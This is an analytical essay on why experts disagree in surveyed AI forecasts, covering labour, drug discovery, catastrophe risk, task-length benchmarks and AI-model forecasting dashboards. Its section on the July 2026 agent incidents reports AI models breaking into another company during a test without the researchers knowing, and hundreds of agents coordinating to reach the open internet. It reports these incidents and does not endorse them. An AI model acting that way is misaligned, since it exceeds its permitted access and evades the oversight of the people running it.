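In the forecasts of working hours, disagreement among experts was about as large as the typical expert's own uncertainty. For 2030, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, and the typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. Switching experts could therefore change the forecast about as much as moving from the low end to the high end of a single expert's range.

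Private evidence alone could hardly produce this much disagreement. For the engineers who shared a prior but used separate instruments, the variance of their opinions divided by each engineer's own variance is n/(1 + n), which is always less than one. If experts share a prior and know how good their evidence is, disagreement should make up less than half of the total variance. The share gets close to half only when the experts have almost no information in common, which is implausible for people who read the same papers and use the same AI systems.

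On one question, disagreement is clearly above that limit. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered using AI, and disagreement makes up 59% of the variance in the forecasts for 2027 and 2030. Either the experts have different priors or interpretations, or their individual ranges are too narrow. Slight overconfidence would be enough, since widening every expert's range by a fifth would make disagreement and individual uncertainty equal. The 59% figure also depends on the tails of the fitted curves, because the experts gave only the middle of their distributions.

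The experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists. If private knowledge of unreleased systems were an important cause of the disagreement, industry employees should have stood out.

### Near and distant dates

Murphy and colleagues give pooled forecasts for several dates on two questions, the drug question and one about what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide.

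| Question | Year | Middle half of pooled forecast | Width (points) | Upper end ÷ lower end | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trips | 2027 | 2.7–20.1% | 17.4 | 7.4 | 47% |
| Driverless trips | 2030 | 6.9–46.2% | 39.3 | 6.7 | 47% |
| AI-discovered drugs | 2027 | 1.1–6.8% | 5.7 | 6.2 | 59% |
| AI-discovered drugs | 2030 | 2.4–15.7% | 13.3 | 6.5 | 59% |
| AI-discovered drugs | 2040 | 8.4–53.8% | 45.4 | 6.4 | 52% |

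The drug forecast is eight times as wide for 2040 as for 2027 in percentage points, but the ratio of its upper end to its lower end barely changes. Experts expect both shares to grow a great deal, and most of the extra width in points comes from that growth. The ratio can understate the widening, though, because the upper end can't go above 100%. In log odds, which account for this limit, the width of the drug forecast increases modestly, from 1.9 to 2.5.

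The last column can be used as a rough test of why the experts disagree. If they have different priors, evidence shrinks their disagreement faster than it shrinks their individual uncertainty, so disagreement should make up a larger share of the variance for distant dates, where evidence is scarcer. If they have private evidence or interpret shared evidence differently, that share should be smaller for distant dates. It is slightly smaller for drugs and the same for driverless trips.

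For working hours, the share of the variance due to disagreement rose from 35% in the forecasts for the end of 2025, then only months away, to 47% in those for 2030. The standard deviation of the pooled forecast grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points between the same two dates, so the part due to disagreement grew from about 3.4 points to 15 and the part due to individual uncertainty from about 4.6 to 16. These forecasts fit the explanation based on different priors, but the three questions together don't favour any single explanation.

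### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold as in the 2022 tournament. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimates that assume neither scenario.

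| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption | Rapid minus slow (points) | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.9 | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 4 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 8 | 5 |

Both summaries give medians without quartiles, so they don't show whether experts disagree more about 2100 than about 2030. The table shows differences between scenarios, not between experts. These differences are larger for 2100 than for 2030 in percentage points but smaller as ratios, and the difference in log odds falls from 2.5 to 1.7. One reason may be that AI that is still only an assistant in 2030 has little time to cause a catastrophe by the end of that year, but could become far more capable by 2100.

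The estimates for 2050 and 2100 are less than half the 5% and 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. FRI recruited some of the tournament's experts through organisations that work on existential risk, whereas it chose LEAP's members because they were prominent experts of the kind policymakers would consult. The lower estimates therefore do not show that experts have become less worried.

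Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come before 2035 as after. The causes they most often expected were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

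The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts here, whereas in the tournament the experts were more worried about AI catastrophe. The gap between the medians is 8 percentage points, larger than the tournament's 4-point gap over an AI catastrophe by 2050, but in log odds it is 0.4, compared with 2.0 in the tournament. People have plenty of experience of infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, so the smaller gap in log odds fits the idea that experts and superforecasters agree more where there is more evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys had different participants and were four years apart.

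Experts don't seem to treat a catastrophe as a bigger version of such accidents. A tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50. On the earlier assumption that a hundredfold increase in deaths makes a disaster ten times less likely, the 62% would imply a chance of roughly 0.02% for a catastrophe by 2050. The median expert's estimate was 2%, a hundred times higher. The difference would be larger without the damage criterion, which makes the smaller event easier to reach. The experts must have had another route to catastrophe in mind, such as losing control of very capable systems, and they could then learn little about its likelihood from a record of small accidents.

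Judging by their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and societies have less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The explanations also suggest that panellists disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI, so two people could expect the same war but disagree about whether AI caused it. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those with higher estimates thought AI was becoming involved in every possible route to disaster, while those with lower estimates thought the other dangers were substantial without it.

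On another question, panellists drew opposite conclusions from a single event. FRI asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic, an AI company, had recently held back its Mythos model voluntarily. Panellists who expected early restrictions took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected later ones argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action. More news would not necessarily have reduced their disagreement.

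### Nine months of progress

In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier. Panellists divided 100% probability among levels of importance that AI might reach by 2040. On this scale, credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity of the century (level 8) and agriculture of the millennium (level 9). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers from 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

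| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels because the superforecasters moved further than the experts did. The public hardly moved, so the gap between them and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Experts and superforecasters seem to have converged because both follow new evidence about AI closely, which most of the public doesn't.

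It is less clear whether individual experts also moved closer together. The share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, which suggests some convergence. However, this measure leaves out the rest of each expert's distribution, and the experts in the other 47% could have moved further apart. Participants also moved in both directions, with 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one, while 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

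The people who lowered their forecasts had seen the same nine months of AI progress as those who raised them. Some may have interpreted it differently, while others may have answered a vague question somewhat differently, as people do when they can't remember their last answer. FRI could estimate how much of the change in forecasts is random by repeating the question after a few weeks in which little had happened.

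Wave 8 also included questions about a more precise measure of progress, METR's estimate of the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. But the groups disagreed widely about when a model would reach eight hours, with a median of 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

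The experts' two forecasts are hard to reconcile. They expected the record to more than double in about eight months, then take three or four years to more than double again. They may have followed the recent trend for the near future and relied on a slower prior for later years, as economists do when their data don't help them predict growth two years ahead. The near forecast soon looked cautious. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Mythos with a time of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

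### What very capable AI would do

Even if METR's results led experts to agree on how capable AI will become, they might still disagree about what it would do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two disagreements by surveying academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters ("superforecasters") and the public. The sample included 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 policy experts and 38 superforecasters, according to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an article about the study in the newsletter Klement on Investing.

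The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. The experts' forecast rose to around 4% in a scenario with rapid AI progress. In that scenario, they also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed roughly half of the fall to AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about these effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views on the pace of AI progress.

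If this is right, evidence of rapid progress could widen disagreement. Suppose four economists all expect 2% growth unless AI progresses rapidly, but disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how it would affect growth.

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Forecast now | Forecast once it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3% | 2.2% | 3% |
| B | 40% | 3% | 2.4% | 3% |
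| C | 20% | 6% | 2.8% | 6% |
| D | 40% | 6% | 3.6% | 6% |

The standard deviation of their forecasts is now about 0.6 percentage points. It would fall only to 0.5 if they agreed that the chance of rapid progress was 30%, but to 0.3 if they agreed instead that rapid progress would bring growth of 4.5%. If rapid progress happened, they would no longer disagree about the pace, but the standard deviation would rise to 1.7, because their doubts about whether AI would become so capable had kept their forecasts close together. If progress turned out to be slow, all four would forecast 2%.

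Estimates of catastrophe have the same structure. Suppose two experts each see a 20% chance of rapid progress and no risk of catastrophe without it. One thinks rapid progress would bring a 1% risk and the other 30%, so their overall estimates are 0.2% and 6%. If rapid progress arrives, their estimates rise to 1% and 30%. The ratio is still 30, but the gap has grown from about 6 percentage points to 29.

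Judging by LEAP's figures, views about the pace of AI progress account for little of the disagreement about catastrophe. In the first wave, Murphy and colleagues asked how panellists would describe AI progress in 2030. The average expert gave 23% to a rapid scenario, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%. Suppose two experts at those quartiles both accept the Wave 9 median estimates of catastrophe for 2100, which are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid. If the second expert's extra 20 points for the rapid scenario all come from the slow one, their estimates of catastrophe will differ by only 1.6 percentage points. Even if one were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid, they would differ by only 8 points.

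In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 spanned about 12 percentage points. The question and the people were different, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by disagreement about the pace of progress before 2030. The participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration had also agreed that AI would probably become very powerful this century, but their estimates of the danger remained far apart.

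Experts can agree about the effects of something unprecedented if they start from the same historical record. Wave 10's questions about the benefits of AI included one on how people around the world would rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 5.44 in 2025 and had barely changed in over a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 or 5.6 in most groups and scenarios. Respondents often pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the rating much.

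Nobody has observed either life satisfaction or a catastrophe in a world with AI that outperforms people at most tasks. But forecasters of life satisfaction have an obvious common starting point, because its past record is long and nearly flat. They could all be wrong, since a record from times of ordinary crises may not apply to a world with such AI. Experts forecasting catastrophe have no similar record to extend, so they have to choose among reference classes that imply very different risks.

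### The agent incidents of July 2026

In summer 2026, evidence emerged about AI's behaviour as well as its capabilities. According to insider.gr's Greek version of a September Bloomberg article, OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other AI companies soon reported similar incidents. OpenAI and METR later revealed that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to get access to the open internet.

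This was a salient event, like those that had led homeowners to buy flood insurance and economists to revise their growth forecasts. Estimates from the same experts shortly before and after it would help show how such events affect disagreement about AI risk. LEAP collected the earlier estimates in Wave 9, which closed on 10 June, about six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Wave 10 closed on 7 July and dealt with benefits. FRI doesn't appear to have published a later wave that repeats the catastrophe questions.

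Other surveys don't fill the gap. All three rounds of questions in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* took place in late 2025, and the answers in AI Impacts' latest survey date from 2024. The Bloomberg article was about how the summer had revived fears of disaster, but it relied on LEAP's estimates from the spring. It also mentions that the head of a safety team at Anthropic publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Without an earlier estimate from the same person, this doesn't show that the incidents changed his or her mind.

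The closest thing to a continuing series comes from AI models. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched a dashboard that collects weekly forecasts from four leading models and reports their median. According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, chooses its own sources and produces a probability with a short explanation.

On 10 September, the models' median estimate of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the median expert's estimate from the spring. The July incidents may have contributed to the gap, but FRI's launch announcement includes no earlier model estimates to show whether they did. Individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All four models could search the same web, so access to private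 evidence is unlikely to explain this fivefold difference.

The dashboard could show how the models' forecasts change after the next incident, but not how human experts respond. It is also unclear how good the models are at this kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this extends to less traditional ones. Narayanan, who advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, still rejects probabilities of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of their earlier essay, he and Kapoor write that the estimates are no more rigorous than they were in 2024.

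FRI could still complete the comparison by asking the same experts the Wave 9 questions again. Their written explanations would be especially useful because they wrote them before July, without knowing what would happen. Panellists who expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules now have some support for their view. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI's chief executive told staff he was open to slowing down, and that Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for slower development and outside evaluation. These panellists might lower their estimates. Others might raise theirs because a company had lost control of its agents without noticing. The average could then stay the same even though the experts disagreed more.

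If FRI asked the panel again, it couldn't check whether the least confident panellists had changed their answers most, because they gave only one probability of catastrophe by each date and didn't say how confident they were in it. Some would also have changed their answers without any incident, and FRI couldn't tell how many from a single set of answers before July.
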